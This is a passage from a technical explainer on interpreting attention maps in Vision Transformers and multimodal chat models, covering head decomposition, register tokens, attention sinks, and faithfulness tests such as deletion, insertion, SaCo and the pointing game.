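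- Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described an attention layer with 100,000 learned features. When they allowed each feature to use only one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They present this as preliminary work.

The evidence is indirect, because the last two results come from substitutes trained to imitate attention layers, and the three heads in the first could all be doing the same thing. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear across several. They also point out that a head can have several functions without superposition, because the many dimensions of its output can keep them separate.

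Attention heads can depend on each other, so a head that attends only to the correct token isn't necessarily best for the model. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a small transformer whose heads put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token on average. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the whole model worse.

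### Why a head attends where it does

Suppose a heatmap reliably shows that a head attended to the dog's ear. It still doesn't show what about the ear attracted the attention. Kamath and colleagues address this question for language models by splitting the match between query and key into readable parts. They first write each token's vector as a sum of learned features, directions that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. If $f_i$ are the features, $a_i$ their strengths in the attending token and $b_j$ their strengths in the attended token, the match before softmax is approximately

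$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\left(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,f_j\right)$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A constant term and an error term cover what the features miss. Each product belongs to one pair of features, so the largest products show which combinations drew the attention. The method also records how much each head contributed to passing a feature from one token to another.

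One test was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The earlier analysis showed only that the model answered B because it attended to "B", which explains little. With the new method, Kamath and colleagues found heads that matched a "correct answer" feature on the option with features for having to answer a multiple-choice question. They confirmed the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to a wrong option, which shifted the model's prediction.

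The method explains the match score, not the final attention weight. Softmax sets each position's weight relative to the others, so a token can receive a high weight because the alternatives matched badly. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head did not attend elsewhere. In the multiple-choice example, they also could not fully explain how the model arrived at the "correct answer" feature, because their features missed part of the computation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to split the matches into readable parts.

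One head's heatmap can look like noise when the head is using information that an earlier head moved. In an example from Luger and colleagues, which used a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch with Ivory Coast. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. Patch tokens exchange information too, so high attention to a patch of plain wall could have a similar explanation.

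### Why averaging the heads doesn't help

Averaging the heads' maps avoids having to choose one head, but it ignores how each head affects the score. In the cancellation example, the average weight on the patch is still 0.8. In another pair of heads, the first might give a dog patch 0.9 of its attention and a grass patch 0.1, but have no effect on the "dog" score. The second gives the dog patch 0.1 and the grass patch 0.9, and every unit of its attention adds 5 to the score. The average map shows both patches at 0.5, although the grass patch contributed 4.5 to the score and the dog patch only 0.5.

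Near-duplicate heads distort the average further, because a pattern that five heads share counts five times. Heads for which no token is relevant also distort it, because softmax still forces their attention weights to sum to 1. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), heads that didn't focus on the relevant token had to attend to irrelevant ones, which made the maps noisy. A modified softmax that let such heads lower their total attention reduced the noise.

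Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's average attention map was sparse, noisy and of little use for locating objects, because most heads attended only weakly to the image. Averaging a few good heads helped only up to a point. Across ten models, the score for outlining the described object was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five. Chefer and colleagues weight the heads by gradients before averaging, which is one way to give more influence to heads that affect the output.

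### Describing CLIP's heads by what they write

A better approach is to examine what each head adds to the output, which researchers call what it "writes". Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt did this for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Because every layer adds its output to the class token, the final image vector is a sum of separate contributions. Leaving normalisation aside, which they handle separately, the part that comes from attention is

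$$\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token at position $i$ entering layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention weight on it in head $h$, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ projects the result into the space that images and captions share. Adding up the terms for one head or one patch gives its contribution. The dot product of that contribution with a caption's vector measures how much it raised or lowered the match. The two cancelling heads would appear as +1.6 and −1.6.

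To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced them with their average over many images, which removes information specific to each image. Replacing the direct contributions of all feed-forward networks this way lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the ViT-L version of CLIP only from 75.3 to 74.1 percent. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, so the researchers focused on the 64 heads in those four layers.

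They labelled each head with an automatic procedure called TextSpan. It starts from 3,498 image descriptions and picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across pictures. It then removes that direction and repeats the search on what is left. Some heads received strikingly consistent descriptions:

| Head (layer, number) | Role | Examples of its descriptions |
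|---|---|---|
| 21, 11 | Geographic location | "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| 22, 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An oval" |
| 22, 11 | Colour | "Image with a red color" |
| 23, 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects" |
| 23, 12 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design" |

CLIP still classified 72.8 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with 60 descriptions per head and everything outside the last four attention layers replaced by its average. The descriptions therefore capture most of what these heads contribute to that task. But only the top few of the 60 are used to suggest a head's role.

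The strongest test of the roles used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds shown on water or land backgrounds. CLIP often misclassifies a water bird on land because it relies on the background. If the location heads are responsible, removing their direct contributions should help. In ViT-L, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7 to 72.9 percent. Removing ten random heads raised it to only 57.7 percent in the best of five attempts, so choosing heads by their labels helped much more than choosing them at random. In the larger ViT-H, the gain was smaller, from 37.2 to 43.3 percent, and random removal did not help.

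Adding up all the heads' contributions at each patch in the same decomposition produces a heatmap. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, these maps reached an average intersection over union of 54.5 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for raw attention and 40.6 percent for rollout.

The method has two main limitations. It measures only each head's direct contribution to the final vector, so an early head that supplies information to later ones seems unimportant. Many heads also have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may not represent a coherent property, that the list of descriptions may lack the right one, or that some heads may make sense only when read together.

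### Three heads that find objects

Kang and colleagues instead choose heads for finding the object that a text describes. They read the attention from the last text token to the image, because that token can gather information from the whole description. They select the heads using two criteria.

The first is the total attention that the head gives to the image. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a head needs an average of at least 0.24. The second is spatial entropy, which measures how scattered the bright patches are. The method marks every patch with above-average attention and groups neighbouring marked patches into clusters. If cluster $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the marked patches, the entropy is

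$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

One cluster of 20 patches has an entropy of 0, while four separate clusters of 5 have an entropy of 1.39. For each of 1,000 pictures with descriptions, Kang and colleagues picked the ten qualifying heads with the lowest entropy. They then ranked the heads by how often they were picked, without using the objects' true positions. Higher-ranked heads tended to fit hand-drawn outlines of the objects better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

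Adding up the maps of the top three heads was enough to locate objects well. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 found the correct box for 87.2 percent of descriptions in the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard benchmark. The best earlier method without extra training reached 65.0 percent, and Shikra-13B, a similar model specially trained to give locations, reached 87.8 percent. Using only one of the two criteria lowered the score to 31.3 percent or less.

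These heads can also hint at why the model made a mistake. When the model failed to find "third from right" in a picture of bananas, one head's map highlighted both the third and the fourth, which is consistent with confusion about position. But the accuracy scores measure whether the heads find objects, not whether the model's answers depend on those heads.

### Testing a claim about a single head

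Different claims about a single head's map need different amounts of evidence. The claim that a head outlines the main object is about location. One can test it by choosing the head on one set of pictures and comparing its maps with object outlines on another, using a centred shape and the head's average map as baselines. Kang and colleagues' fixed heads nearly meet this standard, although they chose to use three heads after comparing scores on RefCOCO's validation set.

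Supporting a claim about a head's role requires a wider range of inputs. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question, and it seemed to help the model repeat relevant information more generally. Testing made-up inputs can reveal limits that natural examples don't show. The researchers tried different years in the same sentence and found that the head that links the two tokens of a year did so strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

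The claim that a model answered "dog" because a head attended to the ear is causal, so testing it requires an intervention on that photograph. The head's contribution from the ear should raise the "dog" score, and blocking its attention to the ear should lower the score more than blocking its attention to other patches. If nothing changes, repeating the test with the other heads' attention frozen can show whether another head compensated. Testing groups of heads can reveal others that cancel the head's effect or share its function. Testing every pair among 144 heads takes 10,296 tests per photograph, so researchers have to decide in advance which groups to examine.

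## Why do attention maps light up empty background?

In many Vision Transformers, the brightest spots on an attention map lie on plain sky, a blank wall or a uniform stretch of lawn, even when the map averages all the heads of the last layer. One such spot can make differences across the rest of the map hard to see. Suppose the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to one patch of sky and 0.01 to each of the 30 patches that show the dog, while the other 165 patches share the remaining 0.2 equally. Rescaling the map from 0 to 1 puts the sky patch at 1 and the dog patches at about 0.02. The dog looks as dark as the lawn, although each dog patch receives about eight times as much attention as a patch of lawn.

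A viewer would conclude that the classifier relies on the sky. Classifiers do sometimes rely on the background, as the one trained on wolves in snow did, but research since 2023 has found another cause for many of these spots.

### Patch tokens with unusually long vectors

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found bright spots on the background in DINOv2's attention maps while investigating why the model worked badly with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels. The maps of DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, also had these spots, but the original DINO's maps did not.

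The tokens at these spots had unusually long vectors at the end of the network. In the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens had a norm, or length, below 100, but 2.37 percent exceeded 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as ordinary tokens. A picture of 256 patches would have about six outliers.

The outliers started to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They formed on patches that, before the first layer, closely resembled their four neighbours, as patches of sky or wall do. They were also more common near the edges of the picture, where photographs mostly show background. In the official DINOv2 model, outliers were also more frequent along vertical stripes, a pattern Darcet and colleagues traced to how the training code resized the position vectors rather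 than to the photographs.

To find out what the outliers contain, they trained simple linear models, called probes, to extract information from one token at a time:

| What the probe had to find | Ordinary patch | Outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's position | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
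| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

An outlier token on empty sky thus contains less information about its own position and pixels than an ordinary patch token, but far more about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Outliers gave higher classification accuracy than ordinary patches on all 14 datasets, but by only two or three points on ImageNet and on a dataset of places.

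Darcet and colleagues infer that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. The probes show that the outlier tokens contain this information, but not that later layers use it.

### Register tokens

If models reuse background patches for storage, extra tokens should make that unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues tested this by training new models with extra tokens called registers. Registers start from learned values, as the class token does, and pass through every layer with the patches. The model discards them after the last layer. Four registers add less than 2 percent to the computation.

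The long outlier vectors disappeared from the patches and now occurred only among the registers. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe could identify the type of aircraft from the register 71.1 percent of the time, close to the 73.3 percent for outliers in the same kind of model without a register. The probe's accuracy on ordinary patches stayed at about 15 percent. The register had therefore largely taken over the outliers' role, and one register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps.

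Registers also made DINOv2 work with LOST. LOST compares the vectors of all patches, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, and adds similar patches until it has an object to draw a box around. The scores below are the percentage of pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007 for which the box was correct:

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
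| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |

DINOv2 with registers still scored below the original DINO's 61.9. OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers, even though they removed its outliers too, probably because Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on its value vectors. The outliers were clearly visible in OpenCLIP's queries and keys but not in its values, so the value matrix seems to cancel whatever makes these tokens unusual. An attention map would still show the outliers because it depends on queries and keys.

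### Moving the spots without retraining

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) looks for the part of the network that creates the outliers. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the long vectors first appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and strong attention to them followed. Fewer than ten neurons in that feed-forward network (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token) were consistently very active at the outliers. DINOv2-Large had a similar group of fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17.

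These "register neurons" also determine where the outliers form. When Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest value to a chosen patch and set its values everywhere else to zero, the long vector and the attention moved to that patch. They could also arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when those neurons received the same high values.

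They then added an extra token filled with zeros and moved the outliers there. This "test-time register" needs no training. It left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3 percent and raised DINOv2's LOST score on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. When they switched off the register neurons instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped by about 20 percent. The model therefore depends on the outliers, but they can be in the extra token instead of in background patches such as sky.

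Another experiment tested what happens to a patch's content when the patch becomes an outlier. CLIP often misclassifies an object with a misleading word written on it. On about 1,000 such pictures, CLIP chose the written word 50.5 percent of the time. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the text lowered this to 7.5 percent, and painting over the text in the average colour lowered it to 7.6 percent. Turning a patch into an outlier therefore erased its content about as effectively as covering it up.

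Cleaner maps do not always match objects better. On ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, a test-time register raised the overlap score of OpenCLIP's average attention map from 34.7 to 40.0, but DINOv2's rose only from 38.3 to 38.9. The DINOv2 model trained with registers scored 33.9, although its maps look cleaner.

### Do all Vision Transformers have outliers?

Most of the evidence about what outliers contain came from a single DINOv2 model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) reassessed the main findings for that model and confirmed them. A probe correctly identified the position of 45.5 percent of ordinary tokens but only 7.6 percent of outliers. Predictions of the ImageNet class were more accurate from outliers (68.3 percent) than from ordinary tokens (50.0 percent).

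In the large DINOv2, some tokens dominated the attention map without having unusually long vectors, so checking vector length alone can miss a misleading spot. Model size was also a poor predictor of outliers. The base version of OpenCLIP had outliers with longer vectors than those in the much larger "huge" version, and a small DeiT-III had outliers, while the small and base versions of DINOv2 had none.

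The idea that outliers store global information fits poorly with Swin and PVT, which process an image in stages of decreasing resolution. In Swin, outliers were slightly better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels, the reverse of the DINOv2 result. In PVT, outliers were worse than ordinary tokens for classification (63.5 against 69.3 percent), but the probe identified their position every time. PVT's outliers always form in the same place, which could explain the perfect score, so it may be weak evidence of what they store.

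Baxevanakis and colleagues also added the registers to the class token and the average patch, but this did not improve classification in the small DINOv2 (82.1 percent with the registers, 82.3 without). The registers' information about the whole image seems to overlap with what the class token already contains.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, found instead that features from outliers mostly corresponded to texture and background, and features from registers mostly to objects and scenes. They extracted these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a token's vector into many features of which only a few are active at once, and used a model that describes images to label them. Deleting the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the original and altered image representations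 by 48.17 percent, compared with 0.31 percent for outlier features.

Deleting the five least active features caused almost the same drop, 47.05 percent, so the large effect does not show that the features deleted first were important in themselves. Replacing one of the four registers with its average had a negligible effect, but replacing two was very disruptive. This suggests that the registers keep the computation stable, whatever the image shows.

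The study is weaker evidence about outliers because it used the small DINOv2, in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found any. It treated the longest 2.37 percent of patch tokens in layer 8 as outliers. Many of these tokens may have been ordinary background patches, which would explain both the texture labels and the tiny effect of deleting their features.

### Attention sinks in chat models

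Chat models that accept images combine an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model. A small network converts the encoder's patch tokens into vectors that the language model can process. The language model receives these vectors, called image tokens, together with the question and generates the answer one token at a time. An attention map for such a model shows how much a word in the question or answer attends to each image token.

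Language models have similar bright spots, called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives extremely high attention but carries little information. The first token of a text is often one, and a common explanation is that a head must still put its attention somewhere when no token is relevant. The survey also counts background patches in Vision Transformers as sinks, but an outlier that reveals the type of aircraft doesn't fully fit the definition, because it carries useful information.

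Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also located objects with three selected heads, found in *See What You Are Told* that the same few image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 stayed bright whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These tokens' vectors had extremely large numbers at two positions, as did the vector of the token that marks the start of the text. They classed a token as a sink if the number at either position was at least 20 times the typical size (the root mean square) of the numbers in its vector.

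Blocking attention to these tokens hardly affected the model's answers. Kang and colleagues also report that most visual sinks lie in the background and contribute very little to the attention output. They treated the attention on the sinks as surplus. Redistributing it to other image tokens, in heads that focus on the image, improved results on a range of benchmarks.

Not all sinks are dispensable. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some of the image encoder's outliers become sinks in the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, these sinks had large values in different positions from the sinks that arise in the language model itself, so Kang and colleagues' result may not apply to them. On average, an encoder sink received 1.13 percent of the attention and a language-model sink 1.27 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for other image tokens.

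Luo and colleagues converted the encoder sinks into words and found that sinks from photographs of cats mostly produced words related to "cat". They then tested LLaVA on 600 image-question pairs, giving it either only these sinks or only the other image tokens. With only the sinks, LLaVA did well on simple images and questions about the whole picture. On questions about details in complex images, leaving the sinks out improved its answers.

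A language model's tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so moving encoder sinks to the front of the image tokens lets all the other image tokens attend to them. In four newer chat models, this raised scores on a visual math test by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The gains are small, but they would be hard to explain if the sinks were useless.

How strongly sinks dominate a map also depends on the layer. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, asked a chat model three questions about a café scene. In the early and final layers, nearly the same spots lit up for every question. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso, and to the clock when it was about the time. A map averaged over all layers can hide this change.

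### What turns an image token into a sink?

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared ten chat models on questions about small objects in large pictures. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if image attention were spread evenly. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, about four sinks per picture held 66 percent of the image attention. The language model had a large effect on this share. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same image encoder with different language models, and sinks held 2 percent of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B.

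The sinks had similar keys. Once the average image key was subtracted, a sink's key pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention. In the models tested, giving image tokens a key in this direction was enough to turn them into sinks. Eight randomly chosen image tokens drew 91 to 97 percent of the image attention when given the text sink's key, but at most 9 percent when given a random key of the same length. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) likewise found that copying a sink's key to another token attracted attention to it, while copying its value did not.

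Zhang, Martin and colleagues used this to remove the sinks. If $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key, scaled to length 1, they changed each sink's key $k_j$ to

$$k_j-\left(k_j\cdot\hat u-m\right)\hat u$$

where $m$ is the median of $k\cdot\hat u$ over all image tokens. The sink then has an ordinary amount of the attracting direction, and its value vector stays the same. The table lists the results for the four models with sinks in which every layer can attend to the whole text:

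| Model | Brightest image token is on the object | Attention on the text sink | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 97% |

The freed attention went to the text sink rather than the object. The object became the brightest part of the map more often only because the sinks were no longer brighter. The answers barely changed because the sinks had contributed little to the attention output. In the layers where they were strongest, they held 29 to 77 percent of the image attention but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output's length. Forcing the freed attention onto the image instead did not improve accuracy, which casts some doubt on the idea that sinks waste attention that would be more useful elsewhere.

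This result seems to conflict with the sharp drop in OpenCLIP's accuracy when Jiang and colleagues switched off its register neurons. Perhaps the chat models had another sink to take over and OpenCLIP did not.

Most layers in Gemma-4 attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so a large image can put the sink at the start of the text out of reach. Image tokens then serve as sinks, but they have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers. Editing their keys changed the model's predictions considerably, so sinks in a chat model can affect its answers.

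Deleting the brightest spots from a map may not correct it either. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary image and question tokens also have keys that point partly along or against the sink's direction. Strengthening a component along that direction raised the attention a token received on average, and strengthening one against it lowered that attention. So even after someone removes the sink, the contrast between the dog and the lawn can still depend partly on the sink's direction.

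### Cropping where the map is bright

Sinks do practical harm when software uses an attention map to decide what to do next. For example, attention-guided cropping enlarges the brightest region and shows it to the model again. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) developed it for small details in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. When the text that answered a question took up less than 0.5 percent of the picture, LLaVA-1.5 was right 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent when it was also shown a crop around that text, located using human annotations.

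The models in the study attended strongly to the correct region in most layers, about equally whether their answers were right or wrong. A bright spot in the right place is therefore not evidence that the answer is correct. LLaVA, for example, could attend to a street sign and still misread it.

To find the region without annotations, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues had to deal with tokens that are bright for every question. They divided the attention for the actual question $q$ by the attention for a general request $q'$, "Write a general description of the image":

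$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q)=\frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Here $x$ is the picture. If a sink receives 0.20 for both the question and the general request, its ratio is 1. If the sign receives 0.03 for the question and 0.01 for the general request, its ratio is 3, so it stands out. But a patch with 0.0009 and 0.0003 also gets a ratio of 3, although it receives almost no attention, which is a weakness of the division.

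Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured how often sinks lead to crops of the wrong region. When the model is uncertain about its next word, their method inserts an enlarged copy of the most attended part of the picture. On questions about small objects, crops chosen from Qwen3-VL-8B's raw attention map missed the target 78 percent of the time. Removing the sinks reduced this to 10 percent.

Accuracy improved less than these figures might suggest. Across the 28 combinations of models and benchmarks tested with both cleaned and raw maps, cropping raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points with cleaned maps and 2.9 with raw ones. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.1 points on the small-object questions even with the raw map. A higher score after cropping is therefore weak evidence that the map highlighted the right place.

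### What a bright patch of sky can mean

Suppose the map for a photograph labelled "dog" is brightest on a patch of sky. This means the class token attended strongly to the token at that position. If that token is an outlier, the model may depend on it, though it would probably work just as well with the outlier on another patch or in a register. The outlier may hold information about the dog and very little about the sky. If the token's value vector is small, the token may contribute almost nothing.

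The classifier may still rely on the sky, perhaps because its training photographs showed dogs outdoors. Changing the sky's colour and texture would test whether those pixels matter. Moving the outlier to a test-time register would test whether its position matters, and blocking attention to the outlier token would test whether the model needs it. If the "dog" score falls only when the token is blocked, the model was using the token but not the sky.

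## How do plain attention maps score when they are tested?

Raw attention and attention rollout do well on some tests and badly on others, partly because the tests measure different things. Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness by changing the picture and recording how the class score responds. The pointing game and mask overlap compare the map with a person's marking of the object, so they measure only whether the map highlights the object. Stability tests check whether small changes to the picture alter the map, and randomisation tests check whether the map depends on what the model has learned.

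### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion and insertion scores that most later studies use. For a photograph that the model labels "dog", the deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least highlighted.
2. Replace the most highlighted few percent with a constant colour, run the model again and record the probability of "dog".
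3. Repeat with the next few percent until nothing of the photograph is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the important pixels first, the probability drops early and the area under its curve is small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0 and 0 as each fifth of the picture disappears, which gives an area of 0.18. If a random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 instead, the area is 0.49. A deletion score is hard to interpret without the random score for the same model and pictures.

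The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the most highlighted pixels first. Here a larger area is better.

*What Helps---and What Hurts* uses a variant that removes all 196 patches one at a time, starting once with the least highlighted and once with the most highlighted, and subtracts the second area from the first. A random order would score about 0. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, so its ranking contains information about what the model uses. But layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers, scored 0.340, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382. The gap was much wider on a two-class test with PASCAL VOC photographs, where rollout scored 0.148, relevance propagation 0.403 and BiCAM 0.463.

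### What to put in place of a removed patch

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained. For insertion, they preferred to start from a blurred image, since restoring pixels on a plain background creates sharp outlines. For example, an oval piece of the photograph on a grey background might look like a balloon.

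Filling patches with a fixed value has a similar problem. If grey squares cover the dog's head and the probability of "dog" drops, the cause may be the loss of important evidence, or it may be that the training data had no pictures like this. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), such pictures change the model's predictions even when the removed pixels are chosen at random. The fill can also add evidence for another class.

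*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes dropping the hidden patches' tokens from a Vision Transformer's input, so that the model receives no false colours or edges. An incomplete list of patches may still be unusual for the model. A convolutional network can't drop patches because it needs a complete grid of pixels.

The choice of fill can change which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine fills on a Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches, using 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking depended too much on the fill to be reliable. The insertion ranking was somewhat steadier, but less so than on a convolutional network.

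A map's score also depends on its shape. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

### Comparing groups of pixels separately

Deletion also removes pixels cumulatively, so the rest of the picture is already gone when it reaches the least highlighted tenth. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* with a photograph of a linnet. Removing the top-ranked 30 percent of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from an advanced method, raw attention or random numbers. Removing the remaining pixels barely changed the confidence, and all three maps received high scores.

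Their alternative, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), divides the pixels into equal groups, usually ten, from most to least highlighted. It replaces one group at a time with the picture's average colour, leaves the others intact, and records how far the probability of the predicted class drops. It then compares every pair of groups. If $s_i$ is the sum of the map's values in group $i$ and $d_i$ is the drop that group causes, the score is

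$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if $d_i\ge d_j$ and −1 otherwise. A pair counts in the map's favour if the more highlighted group mattered at least as much, and against it if not. Pairs with a large difference in highlighting count more.

For example, suppose three groups have sums of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and cause drops of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group has the largest sum and causes the largest drop, so the differences between its sum and the other two, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. The second group has a larger sum than the third but causes a smaller drop, so the difference between their sums, 0.2, is subtracted. Dividing the result by the total of the three differences, 1.0, gives a SaCo of 0.6. The maximum is 1, and a random map scores 0 on average.

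Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three Vision Transformers and three sets of pictures. On the common cumulative measures, random maps performed about as well as advanced methods and better than some of them. The order of removal also mattered. Integrated gradients scored best on three measures that removed the most highlighted pixels first, but worst on one that removed the least highlighted first. SaCo put random maps close to 0 on all three sets. Some of its ImageNet results, averaged over the three models, were:

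| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |

Both plain attention maps, rollout and raw attention from the last layer, did better than random and Grad-CAM but much worse than Chefer and colleagues' rule, which weights attention by gradients. Rollout consistently beat raw attention. Raw attention beat integrated gradients when the picture was divided into 5 or 10 groups, but lost when it was divided into 20.

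SaCo also has weaknesses. It still fills pixels with a constant colour, although the usual version fills only a tenth of them at a time. It also considers only which of two drops is larger, so a drop of 0.002 against one of 0.001 counts as much as 0.5 against 0.1. When several groups of pixels show the dog, hiding one may cause almost no drop, and tiny differences then determine the score.

### Finding the object

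The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point on the map lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. The score is the share of hits. Mask overlap compares the object's outline with more of the map rather than just its brightest point. Researchers measure it with intersection over union or with the energy-based pointing game, which measures the share of the map's total value that lies inside the outline.

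A faithful map can fail these tests, as Chung and colleagues warned for medical images. In Petsiuk and colleagues' example, a classifier labels a photograph "car" because of the road, so a faithful map highlights the road and misses the box around the car. The pointing game also depends on a single point, so one attention sink in the sky can turn a hit into a miss.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, included the pointing game in a benchmark of 13 explanation methods and 8 models, all on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One model was a convolutional network and seven were transformers. Rollout was undefined on six of the seven because they have no class token whose attention it could trace through the layers. Its results therefore come only from ViT-B/16:

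| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is more stable) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | 0.406 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.706 |

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with their tests, hides random combinations of regions and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation to transformers. Sparseness measures how much a map concentrates its values in a few places rather than spreading them evenly.

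A randomly chosen point hit the box 61 percent of the time, because the boxes covered 59 percent of the picture on average. Rollout hit it 64 percent of the time. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The plain gradient of the class score did little better than rollout, at 65 percent.

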